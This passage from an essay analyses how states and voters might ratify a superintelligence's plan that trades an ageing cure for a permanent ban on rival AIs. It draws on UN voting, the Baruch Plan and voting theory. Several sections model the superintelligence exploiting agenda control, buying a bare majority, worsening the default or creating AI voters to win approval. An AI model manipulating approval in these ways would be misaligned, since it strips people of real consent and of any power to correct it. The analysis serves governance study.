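Existing bodies handle this problem in different ways.

| Body | Who votes | What a major decision needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states, one vote each | Two thirds of the states voting yes or no | Nobody |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent members | Nine votes and no veto | China, France, Russia, the UK or the US |
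| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 191 states, with votes that largely follow economic size | 85% of votes for the biggest decisions | The US, with about 16.5% |
| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 35 states, one vote each | A simple majority, or two thirds on some matters | Nobody |

The General Assembly treats states most equally, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can issue orders that bind every member and can authorise force. Its approval of the ageing plan would be hard to win, since any of the five permanent members could veto it. The veto would also make a rejection harder to enforce. If the Council rejected the plan and an American superintelligence went ahead anyway, a resolution to punish the builders could pass only if the United States voted for it or abstained.

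Some IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, so any share above 15% is enough to block them. The United States can do this alone. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 40% of the world's people but only about 14% of the votes, so they fall just short. Weighted voting makes some sense in a fund that lends its members' money, but much less for a decision about how long people live and who holds power over them.

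IAEA inspectors establish the facts at nuclear sites, and the agency's board then judges whether a state has broken its commitments. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar agency could run independent trials of the ageing treatment before its board voted. But there may be nobody who understands a superintelligence as well as nuclear inspectors understand a centrifuge. The Iranian case also went on to the Security Council, where permanent members have vetoes.

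### Counting states or counting people

A two-thirds majority of the General Assembly's 193 members is 129 states. By the UN's 2024 population estimates, the 129 smallest range from Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, to Chile, with about 20 million. Together they have roughly 710 million people, just under 9% of humanity. They could approve the ageing plan even if the governments representing the other 91% voted against it. Any 65 states could block it, and the 65 smallest contain less than 1% of humanity.

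The rule counts only states that vote yes or no, so low attendance makes the figures more extreme. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records a vote of 117 to 2 with two abstentions, so 72 members did not vote. If only 119 states voted yes or no on the ageing plan, 80 could approve it, and the smallest 80 have about 2% of the world's people.

These are limits rather than predictions, because small states rarely all vote the same way. Iceland and Eritrea, for example, have little in common besides being small. But small states' votes would probably be the cheapest to buy. A milder distortion is certain, because India and Tuvalu each have one vote, although India has about 150,000 times as many people.

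The European Union avoids much of this by counting both states and people. Many decisions of its Council need the support of 55% of member states, containing at least 65% of the EU's population. Applied to the world, that would mean 107 states with about 5.3 billion people. Under the population rule alone, China and India could together block a plan, because they have slightly more than 35% of humanity. The EU guards against this by requiring at least four states to block a decision on population grounds.

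A double majority of this kind would be much fairer than one vote per state, but it would not make the losers comply. The United States could lose such a vote and still have three quarters of the computing power.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous new technology under international control. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, produced by an American committee in March 1946 and much of it by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants itself, leaving only safer work to nations. Inspectors who found a country running its own enrichment plant could treat that as a warning without having to establish the plant's purpose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

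Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, wanted a tougher version. On 14 June 1946, he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

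Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first, settle the controls afterwards, and keep the veto. On 30 December the commission backed Baruch's approach by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued without success, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

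The veto was the most public disagreement but probably not the decisive one. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the original committee, thought Baruch's change was pointless because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule. The plan's timing was a bigger obstacle, since Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors and stop his bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. He also expected to lose votes in the new authority because most UN members sided with Washington. Some historians doubt that Washington ever expected him to accept, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan a serious attempt.

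Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) draws lessons from the episode for technologies of this kind. The ageing plan would make a similar demand of whichever country was in second place. That country's government would have to close its AI programme for good before it could know whether the remaining AI would keep its promises. China's position today resembles Stalin's in 1946. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

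The comparison isn't exact. Baruch could offer the Soviet Union only a share in atomic energy, whereas the treatment would be worth a great deal to any ageing head of government and to everyone they governed. But Baruch's monopoly would have belonged to an organisation of states, which its members could have reformed by treaty, while the monopoly under the ageing plan would belong to the superintelligence.

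### From a citizen to a delegate

A citizen has only indirect influence over an international body. She votes for a party, the party forms a government, the government appoints a delegate, and the delegate votes on the plan. Even in a democracy, the delegate's vote may reflect few citizens' views on the plan. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote, on a turnout of about 60%. About one registered voter in five therefore chose the government whose delegate would cast Britain's entire vote, and hardly any of them were thinking about superintelligence when they did.

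An international body could approve a plan that most of humanity opposes, even if every delegate votes the way most people at home want. Suppose the body gives each state votes in proportion to its population and needs a simple majority. A plan could then pass with the support of just over half the people in countries containing just over half of humanity, which is little more than a quarter of everyone. With one vote per state and a two-thirds rule, narrow majorities in the 129 smallest countries would be enough, and those add up to less than 5% of humanity.

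Citizens have delegated nothing to a government that nobody elected. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, classed 91 countries as autocracies and 88 as democracies in 2024, and put 72% of the world's people in the autocracies. That share includes India, whose classification as an autocracy is open to dispute. Without India the share is about 54%, so either way most people live under governments they cannot freely vote out.

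An unelected government may still be a good judge of some questions for its people, such as whether the treatment is safe. The ban is different because it so directly affects a ruler's own interests. A dictator might oppose it because he fears that an unrivalled AI would remove him, or support it because he has been promised that he can stay in power. Neither vote would show what his subjects wanted. On Pettit's view of freedom, the approval of the dictator's delegate would give the superintelligence no authority over those subjects, because they have no control over the delegate.

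Excluding governments that represent their citizens badly would be worse in some ways. Their citizens would have no representative at all, and the governments would still have their armies and laboratories. A body that includes these governments can reasonably claim that those able to wreck the plan have promised not to. That promise is valuable, but a bargain between governments doesn't amount to humanity's consent.

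### When would such a body have the right to decide?

No international body meets the standards that people expect of a democratic state, yet many people accept that some of them have a right to make rules. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, try to explain when they do. As the 2006 abstract puts their position, they want a middle course between treating the consent of states as sufficient and demanding full democracy. Their standard has three main parts:

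1. Democratic states must consent to the institution and must go on consenting.
2. It must respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and keep to its own goals and procedures.
3. It must provide reliable information, so that outsiders can check whether it meets the other conditions and can challenge its aims.

The standard fits an organisation such as the World Trade Organization, which makes rules for years and can change them. A new body that voted on superintelligences' plans could also meet it at first, but approving the ban in this plan would end the conditions that made the body legitimate. Democracies that agreed to the ban could not withdraw their consent twenty years later. The body could only accept or reject the plan, so it would never consider the most obvious alternative, the treatment without the ban. Outsiders might also be unable to check the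 superintelligence's claims, even if the body published every document it had.

Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the results they bring, even if they are undemocratic and grew out of unfair bargaining. On that view, the Security Council could have some right to rule on the plan if it tended to rule well, even though it gives vetoes to the victors of 1945.

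Lefkowitz, however, does not demand global democracy. He argues that people in different countries do not yet depend on one another so much that justice between them requires a common legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty. That is plausible for fishing quotas and tariffs, but a single AI that prevented every government from building another would create a great deal of such dependence at once, and his reason would no longer apply. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), which disagrees directly with Buchanan and Keohane, describes a widening gap between what international institutions can do and what justifies their doing it. A ban on building other AIs would widen that gap further than anything these institutions have done so far.

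### Joint ownership of the machine

Several researchers propose involving states earlier, by having them build advanced AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a secure laboratory created by treaty, with inclusive membership. The laboratory would begin with narrow systems for scientific tasks, such as curing cancer or extending life, and move on to general-purpose AI only if these systems proved safe enough. If the early work succeeded, people might get a treatment for ageing without having to accept a permanent ruler in exchange.

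*Taking control* (2023) would make MAGIC the only project in the world allowed to develop AGI, and promises "democratic oversight" of it. Work would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and beneficial, but the paper doesn't say how many of them would have to agree. With one vote per member and a two-thirds rule, small states could approve a plan over American and Chinese objections, whereas if every leader had a veto, any one of them could block it.

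Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is more specific about votes. Its model is Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western states founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member, Comsat, started with 61% of the votes, and a later agreement capped each member at 40%.

In Forethought's version, a small group of democracies would found the project. Each country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. Votes would be proportional to ownership, and the United States would have 52%. If approval required a simple majority, the United States could decide on the ageing plan alone. If it required two thirds, the United States would need partners with about another 15%, but it would still have a veto.

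This is in tension with one of the proposal's aims, to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The justification is mostly practical: the United States is ahead and has little reason to join a project that others control. Partners with seats on the board would also see what was happening, which they would not if the United States built the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves voting shares to future work.

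Either body would have a conflict of interest in judging the plan, because its members would be deciding whether to use a superintelligence they had paid for. Votes in proportion to investment would also exclude countries too poor to invest, much as the veto that Yudkowsky once considered giving his institute's donors would have excluded people who had never heard of the institute. However, Forethought wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and a board that took this seriously would have to reject the ban.

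### What the forums of late 2026 can decide

No existing forum could ratify a superintelligence's plan. The UN has two bodies that deal with AI in general, both created by the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) and limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, and its co-chairs write a summary.

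Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the UN's AI panel, and richer countries fiercely opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summaries for policymakers. The AI panel's independence would help it judge a plan, but it has no inspectors. If nearly all the research on the ageing plan came from the superintelligence, the panel would be summarising the superintelligence's own account.

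The UN has usually acted on AI without voting. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a Chinese-sponsored resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote and a series of Security Council meetings at which no one voted. Agreement is easier when a text commits countries to little. The Assembly also set up the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members, which it lost 117 to 2. It called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. If the United States objects this strongly to a panel that can only write reports, it is unlikely to let the Assembly decide what an American superintelligence may do.

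The first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, ended with a call for inclusive and collaborative governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, found that the Americans and the Chinese attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments. The same week, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are due to seek common understandings on priorities, which will feed into a later UN review, but they have no power to approve or forbid anything.

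The United States and China announced a separate dialogue in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, which say the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The Chinese statement calls the subject AI, and the American one calls it "super intelligence", which the Trump administration uses to mean all AI, not only systems far beyond human ability. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. For the channel to work well, according to the technology analyst Paul Triolo in VOA, each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on.

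In November, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced something closer to ratification. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. An AI could then propose an attack but not launch one on its own authority. This is Bessent's account of a promise between two leaders. Each country would supply its own human, and the other six and a half billion people on Earth would have no part in the decision. Neither government could easily tell whether the other's officer had studied the AI's proposal or simply approved it.

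## Who should have a vote, and how large a majority should approval need?

A promise between Washington and Beijing leaves out most of humanity, but it isn't obvious who should vote on the ageing plan. A vote can't settle this, because somebody would first have to choose who takes part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Laura Valentini describes three main answers: a say for everyone a decision affects, for everyone it subjects to commands, or for people who share a nationality or culture.

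Shared culture is a poor basis for deciding who votes on a plan that binds the whole world, and the other two answers both lead to a worldwide vote. Every government and company on Earth would have to obey the ban on rival AIs. The ban would also affect everybody, and so would ageing if voters rejected the plan.

### Everyone the plan might affect

The standard defence of the all-affected principle is the philosopher Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Goodin noticed that people often can't tell whom a decision affects until they have made it. Suppose approving the ageing plan would affect only an engineer in Bangalore, who could no longer build a rival AI, and rejecting it would affect only a ninety-year-old woman, who would die. If only those affected by the actual result could vote, nobody could draw up the electoral roll until the result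 was known.

His solution is to include everyone whom any possible result might affect. Since a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could always have gone to another, he concludes that in principle virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that people adopted the principle to draw boundaries, and this version draws none. That objection has little force against a worldwide vote on a plan that would govern the whole world, though it works well for a local decision such as a village car park.

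Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. A million outsiders could outvote a thousand people whose lives are at stake. Goodin had argued that voters with no interest in the result would vote at random and cancel each other out, but Lagerspetz replies that people often vote out of prejudice, or from "nosy" preferences about how others should live. Somebody who thinks it wrong to outlive one's natural span can refuse the treatment, so she has a weak claim to vote on whether her neighbour may take it. Her claim is stronger if people who never age would keep all the good jobs and houses. She has a much stronger claim to vote on the ban on rivals, because she can't opt out of it.

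If people get a vote because they have interests, it is also unclear why the woman of ninety and a boy of nine should have equal votes when their stakes are so different. But weighting votes by stakes would require somebody to measure the stakes, and the superintelligence would probably be best at that.

Foreigners are the easiest outsiders to include, since they can cast their own votes. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that geographical electorates made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours. States now affect people far away, and many claim the right to prosecute foreigners for acts committed abroad, such as piracy, terrorism or forging the state's currency. People who already have the vote tend to resist extending it to others, as middle-class Britons did after winning theirs in 1832.

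A vote of all the world's adults may sound unrealistic. In *Global democracy*, Goodin (2010) points out that mass voting came late in national democracies too, and suggests making the powerful more accountable as a first step. Widening the vote gradually is sensible for ordinary laws, because people who gain the vote later can change them, but those people could not undo an irreversible decision.

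### Children, descendants, animals and machines

Nearly three in ten people alive today are under 18. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents an extra vote for each child. The usual objection is that this gives parents more power without giving children any. It is especially serious here because parents and grandparents have a much stronger reason than children to accept the first offer. A nine-year-old boy could wait forty years for a plan without the ban and still have most of the benefit, but his father might not live that long and his grandmother almost certainly wouldn't. Lowering the voting age to 16, as Austria did in 2007, would include teenagers who can disagree with their parents, but it would still exclude younger children.

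People who haven't been born can't choose or dismiss a representative. Lagerspetz therefore thinks that appointing someone to speak for them may improve a decision but doesn't amount to participation. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require anyone to include them. This counterintuitive claim resembles an idea that the philosopher Derek Parfit made familiar. Large decisions change who meets whom, and so who is born. People born under the ban might never have existed without it, in which case they couldn't complain that it had made them worse off. Most people would still think it matters what kind of world their descendants inherit.

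A few countries have appointed guardians for future generations. Israel's parliament created a commission in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary gave the job to an ombudsman in 2008, then downgraded the post to deputy ombudsman in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. A guardian with a veto over the ageing plan would face far greater pressure than these offices have, because voters would be dying while the guardian deliberated, and future generations couldn't object if the guardian gave in.

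Animals have interests but no opinion about the ban. For some years the canton of Zurich employed a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases, but in 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters voted against requiring one in every canton. If a trustee voted for animals, it would also be unclear how many votes the trustee should have. A single vote would be only symbolic, but with one vote per animal, chickens would outvote people by about three to one. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to admit chimpanzees, even though humans keep chimpanzees in cages.

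Sentient AIs might be able to vote, but anyone with enough computers could make more of them. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, sets out three options. A society can deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new persons, or accept that voting power goes to whoever will pay for the most copies. It could make votes hereditary so that the total never grows, but new minds without an inheritance would have no vote. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving more voting weight to digital minds that run faster, and so cost more to run. This would make extra votes expensive, but rich people could still buy them.

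In a vote on the ageing plan, the superintelligence might be able to create a billion sympathetic AI voters overnight. Organisers could exclude them by closing the electoral roll at a date before the superintelligence existed, but this would also exclude any later AI that really could suffer under the plan.

### How the threshold limits the proposer

The result also depends on what share of voters must say yes. A supermajority rule sets that share above one half. The economic model that best shows its effect is in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which studies votes where a body such as a school board offers local people a budget to take or leave. If voters reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law. The board in the model wants the largest budget it can get and knows exactly what each voter would accept. A superintelligence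 might come closer to knowing this than any real school board.

Suppose that plans differ only in how much of the world's affairs they put in the superintelligence's hands. The default is 0 and the superintelligence wants 10. Five voters would ideally choose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, since they all see some benefit in its help. Each dislikes having too much as strongly as having too little, so she prefers a plan *x* to the default as long as *x* is less than twice her ideal. (As Romer and Rosenthal do, assume that she votes yes if the two are equally good.)

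| Who must approve | Plan the superintelligence proposes | Total distance from the five ideals |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2 to 10, depending on the judge | 7 to 35 |
| Three of the five | 6 | 15 |
| Four of the five | 4 | 7 |
| All five | 2 | 7 |
| Nobody (the default continues) | 0 | 15 |

Under a simple majority, the decisive voter is the one whose ideal is 3, because her vote gives the two more willing voters a majority. She accepts up to 6, so the superintelligence proposes 6. All five voters would prefer 5 to 6, but they cannot propose it. As a group, they end up no closer to what they want than if they had rejected the plan.

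Romer and Rosenthal analysed only simple majorities, but the same reasoning applies to other rules. Requiring four votes brings the plan down to 4, and requiring unanimity brings it down to 2. The total distance from the voters' ideals is the same, but under unanimity three of the voters get less of the superintelligence's help than they want. A judge drawn at random from the five would approve 6 on average, the same as a majority. But if the builders could choose the judge, they could pick the voter whose ideal is 5 and get all 10.

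Romer and Rosenthal found that a proposer gains more when the default is worse. If the default in the example falls from 0 to −2, the decisive voter under a simple majority accepts up to 8. A four-vote rule then gives the superintelligence 6, the same as a simple majority did when the default was 0, so the worse default cancels the benefit of the higher threshold.

Oregon provides evidence for this. Before 1987, many of its school districts had a default budget of zero or very little. The state then introduced a safety net, which guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in cash terms if voters said no. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for high spending by threatening voters with the default. A safety net for the ageing plan might be a well-funded human research programme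 on ageing, or an obligation on the superintelligence to submit another plan within a year. With either in place, voters would lose less by rejecting the plan.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the default that applies if voters reject a proposal, and the proposer can't change it. If a superintelligence could make the default worse, voters would accept plans they would otherwise reject, whatever majority approval required.

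### Paying a majority with a minority's losses

Every voter in that example faces the same plan, but a real plan could also reward some people at others' expense. Suppose five people hold 20 each, or 100 altogether, and a plan would replace those holdings with a total of 200. The superintelligence offers 21 to each person whose approval it needs and nothing to the others, and keeps the rest.

| Approvals needed | Paid to the five | Left for the superintelligence | Change in the five people's total |
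|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 21 | 179 | −79 |
| Three of the five | 63 | 137 | −37 |
| Four of the five | 84 | 116 | −16 |
| All five | 105 | 95 | +5 |

If five people have 20 each, a superintelligence could win a simple majority for a plan that gives three of them 1 more each and takes everything from the other two. The plan doesn't need to create any wealth. If it shrank the total from 100 to 70, the superintelligence could still give the three a total of 63 and keep 7. Only unanimity guarantees that nobody ends up worse off in their own judgment.

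*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) sets out the best-known theory of this kind of bargaining. In one version, a legislator chosen by lottery makes each proposal, and the others can't amend it. The theory predicts that the first proposal passes, that only a bare majority receives anything, and that the proposer takes the largest share. If five legislators divide 200 and nobody minds waiting, each can expect 40 on average if the first proposal fails. The proposer must therefore give two others 40 each to win their votes, and keeps 120.

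Voters on a superintelligence's plan would be in a weaker position than voters who take turns making proposals, because they could never propose a plan themselves. They would compare the offer with what they already have, so if each has 20, an offer of 21 would be enough to win their votes.

Real people may demand a larger share than the theory predicts. In a laboratory test by Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), players who could not amend proposals did move towards bare majorities, but the winners shared the benefits more equally than predicted. When players could amend proposals, agreement took longer and the division was fairer. Some voters might therefore refuse 21 because they resented the superintelligence keeping 137. It could win them over by offering 40, and the two people left out would still get nothing.

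### What a high threshold costs

Unanimity does well in both examples, yet hardly any large group uses it. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why. A higher threshold gives each person less reason to fear that others will impose a harmful decision on her, but reaching agreement takes more time and effort. Both climb steeply near unanimity, when each remaining person realises that she can demand a large concession for her vote. The best threshold minimises the total burden of expected harm, time and effort. It should be higher for a permanent ban on rivals than for a plan that people could reverse the following year.

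The coalition example assumes that people accept 21 when the superintelligence offers it. Under unanimity, any one of them could hold out for most of the 95 that the superintelligence would otherwise keep. From 1652, a single deputy in Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Under King Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, almost every session broke up without making laws.

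Among five billion voters, unanimity would simply mean no. If one person in a million refuses every plan on principle, that makes 5,000 refusals. Even in an assembly of 101, if each member independently has a 99% chance of approving, all of them approve only about 36% of the time. (Unanimity can also give members a reason to vote yes against their own judgement, since one person's no matters only if everyone else has said yes.)

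In 1969, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor made a mathematical case for simple majority. Suppose a woman is one of five voters and doesn't know what proposals will come up. Each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, and she minds the approval of one she opposes as much as the rejection of one she supports. Under a simple majority, she gets the result she voted for unless at least three of the other four disagree with her, so her chance is 11/16, or about 69%. If approval needs four votes, her chance falls to 62.5%. Under unanimity it is about 53%, because she can block any proposal she opposes, but one she supports passes only one time in sixteen. Rae and Taylor showed that under these assumptions no other threshold does better than a simple majority.

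In a vote on the ageing plan, few people would consider the two mistakes equally bad, because approving the ban is permanent and rejecting it usually isn't. That is a good reason to favour the default, but a supermajority also protects a bad default. A two-thirds rule would let just over a third of voters choose death for the woman of ninety or, if the default is a race to build an uncontrollable AI, choose that race for everyone. British Columbia's 60% rule, by contrast, preserved a voting system that the province could reconsider later.

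### Ninety per cent of the votes is not ninety per cent certainty

Under the earlier rule, a single voter approves a plan only if the probability that it is good exceeds *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is the loss from a bad plan and *G* is the gain from a good one. This threshold is 90% when the loss is nine times the gain. It applies to how confident one voter must be, so it doesn't imply that approval should need 90% of the votes.

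The share of voters who approve a plan is different from the probability that the plan is good. Suppose every voter reads the same report and becomes 80% sure that the plan is good. If each needs to be 90% sure to approve it, they should all vote no, and support is zero. If another test then raises everyone's confidence to 91%, support jumps to 100%, though confidence has risen by only 11 percentage points.

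A narrow majority can be strong evidence that a plan is good. Suppose the plan is as likely to be good as bad before the vote, and 101 people judge it independently, are each right 55% of the time, and vote for whichever answer seems more likely. Each yes multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 55/45, and each no divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of yes and no votes matters. A vote of 56 to 45 multiplies the odds by (55/45)¹¹, or about 9. The plan is then about 90% likely to be good, although only 55% of the group voted for it. Among 1,001 such people, a vote of 506 to 495 would be equally strong evidence. This doesn't hold if the voters all rely on one source, as an assembly's five witnesses might.

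Voters' stakes also affect the share who vote yes. The woman of ninety, who has little to lose, might reasonably vote yes if she were 30% sure, while the boy's parents might want to be 95% sure on his behalf. An older electorate could therefore approve a plan that a younger one would reject on the same evidence.

Requiring 90% approval might also apply the same caution twice. If voters already refuse to approve a plan until they are 90% sure, requiring 90% of them to agree adds another margin of safety, which needs a separate justification. The formula is useful advice to each voter, but the case for a supermajority depends on limiting what the proposer can extract and protecting people in the minority.

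### Two majorities at once

Some countries protect minorities by requiring majorities in different regions, so that a few regions can't carry a vote alone. Constitutional changes in Switzerland need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Zurich and Uri each count as one canton, although Zurich has about forty times as many people. In 2013, 54.3% of voters supported an amendment on family policy, and in 2020, 50.7% supported an initiative to make companies answer for human rights abuses abroad. Both failed because most cantons voted no.

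Australia requires a national majority and majorities in at least four of its six states to change its constitution. Of the 45 changes put to voters since federation, eight have passed. Five others won a national majority but not enough states, including a 1977 proposal on election timing that had 62% support.

Double majorities help minorities that live together, such as the inhabitants of a small canton, but not those scattered across a country. They can also overrepresent people whose borders happen to favour them. In a vote on the ageing plan, age might be a better dividing line than geography. Organisers could require a majority of the under-40s as well as a majority overall, so that older voters couldn't accept a permanent ruler on behalf of the people who would live under it longest. But younger voters, who have time to wait for a better plan, could then deny the treatment to older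 people who don't.

### Rights that no majority can vote away

A threshold below 100% can't protect every voter, and no threshold directly protects those without a vote. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20% of humanity cares about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, since the rule wouldn't harm those voters. An 85% threshold would block the rule, but only because 20% of voters happened to care about others.

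Christian Rovner, who corresponded with Yudkowsky about CEV, was uncomfortable with possibilities like this. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner believed in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, but that an AI could learn about such rights only from people. He asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's belief in a right to have power over him if most people didn't recognise that right. Rovner said he wanted it to have power only over the minority themselves.

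Yudkowsky thought that even this would make a choice on humanity's behalf, because it would fix in advance that each individual's will comes first. He argued that a collective system could later become an individualist one, but that people could not move from an individualist system to a collective one. He also doubted that he could write the list of rights himself, and expected at least three of any ten he chose to be wrong. He conceded that the majority would later say he should never have put the real rights to a vote. All he could offer Rovner in the meantime was the Last Judge, or whatever other check a mature theory of safe AI required.

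Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against rights built permanently into the AI's goals. A list that only restricts which plans may go to a vote has much less power, because it can block a future but can't select one. That makes it closer to the off switches he allowed than to the steering wheels he forbade. A mistaken right on the list may cause humanity to miss a good plan until people correct the list, whereas voters who approve a bad permanent plan may never be able to correct it.

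Germany uses both kinds of protection. Amending its constitution takes two thirds of each chamber of parliament, but Article 79 forbids any amendment that would affect the basic principles of human dignity and democracy, however large the majority.

Suitable rights could provide some of the protection of unanimity without letting one person block a plan to get more. If a plan had to offer everyone the same terms, the superintelligence in the coalition example couldn't win three people's votes at the expense of the other two. Even under a simple majority, it would have to give all five people 21 each to win three votes, which would leave it 95. A rule against cruelty would also protect animals and sentient AIs without anyone having to decide how many votes they should have.

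If people had a right not to permanently lose their power to change course, the ageing plan could not go to a vote until the superintelligence dropped the ban or gave it an end date. Today's children and later generations could then reconsider the plan for themselves, which would serve them better than a proxy vote. Requiring a moderate supermajority, such as 60%, could still limit what the superintelligence gained from the remaining terms.

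However, a court could misread these rights, or face a plan written to satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose. Like a high threshold, rights can also keep a terrible default in place. If a hostile AI were a month from completion and only a permanent ban could stop it, the right that kept the ban off the ballot would leave everyone exposed to that AI. The right could include an exception for emergencies, but the superintelligence would then have a reason to claim an emergency.

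## Would people have reasons to vote against their own judgement?

A 60% threshold works as intended only if people vote yes when they prefer the plan to the default and no when they don't. Strategic voters instead vote against their own view of the plan to get a better result.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that use voters' rankings to pick one winner from three or more possible outcomes. Under any such rule, either one person dictates the result or some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting what she wants. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is often mistaken for a proof that strategic voting is unavoidable, but it covers only rules of this kind. Suppose the ballot listed the ageing plan with a permanent ban on rival AIs, the same plan with a fifty-year ban, and the default, and the option with the most votes won. A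 voter who liked the fifty-year ban best, but saw that it was running a distant third, would have a reason to vote for her second choice.

With only two options, that reason disappears. Suppose a voter prefers the plan to the default. If her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome given how everyone else votes, voting yes gets her the plan and voting no gets her the default. Otherwise, her vote makes no difference. Voting yes therefore never leaves her worse off than voting no, whatever the threshold.

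The argument that a voter has no reason to vote against her own judgement depends on four conditions. The vote must be the last one on the matter. She must know which option she prefers without needing information that other voters hold. An extra no vote must never help the plan to pass, and she must care only about the result. A vote on a superintelligence's plan could easily fail all four conditions.

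### Rejecting a plan to get a better one

Suppose a voter values the ageing plan at 60, the treatment without the ban at 100, and the default at 0. If voters reject the plan, there is a probability *q* that they will get the version without the ban. Otherwise the default continues. Waiting costs her 5 either way. She should vote no if

100 × *q* − 5 > 60,

that is, if *q* is above 65%. A voter who thinks a better version is 70% likely should therefore reject a plan that she much prefers to the default. The woman of ninety might value the plans in the same way but have a 30% chance of dying before the second vote. Waiting is then worth only 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 − 5, or 44, to her, so she should vote yes. If enough younger voters hold out and no better version follows, almost everyone gets the option they like least.

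Limiting the number of plans would reduce this temptation. Yudkowsky allowed the programmers about three tries (1.6 bits). Suppose voters get up to three plans, each plan's value to the decisive voter is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and waiting costs nothing. She should accept any third plan, since it is the last, and it will be worth 50 to her on average. So she should reject the second plan unless it is worth more than 50, and the first unless it is worth more than 62.5. Yudkowsky thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen solutions. If the voter could see that many plans, she should reject the first unless it was worth about 90.

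### What a superintelligence learns from a no

A superintelligence would choose its offers deliberately, so whether voters gain by holding out for a better plan depends on what it knows about them. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, models a proposer who keeps making offers until voters accept one. If the proposer knows everyone's preferences, it asks for the most that the decisive voter would accept. That voter accepts at once, because the proposer would ask for the same again if she refused. A superintelligence that could predict people well enough to carry out CEV might be in this position.

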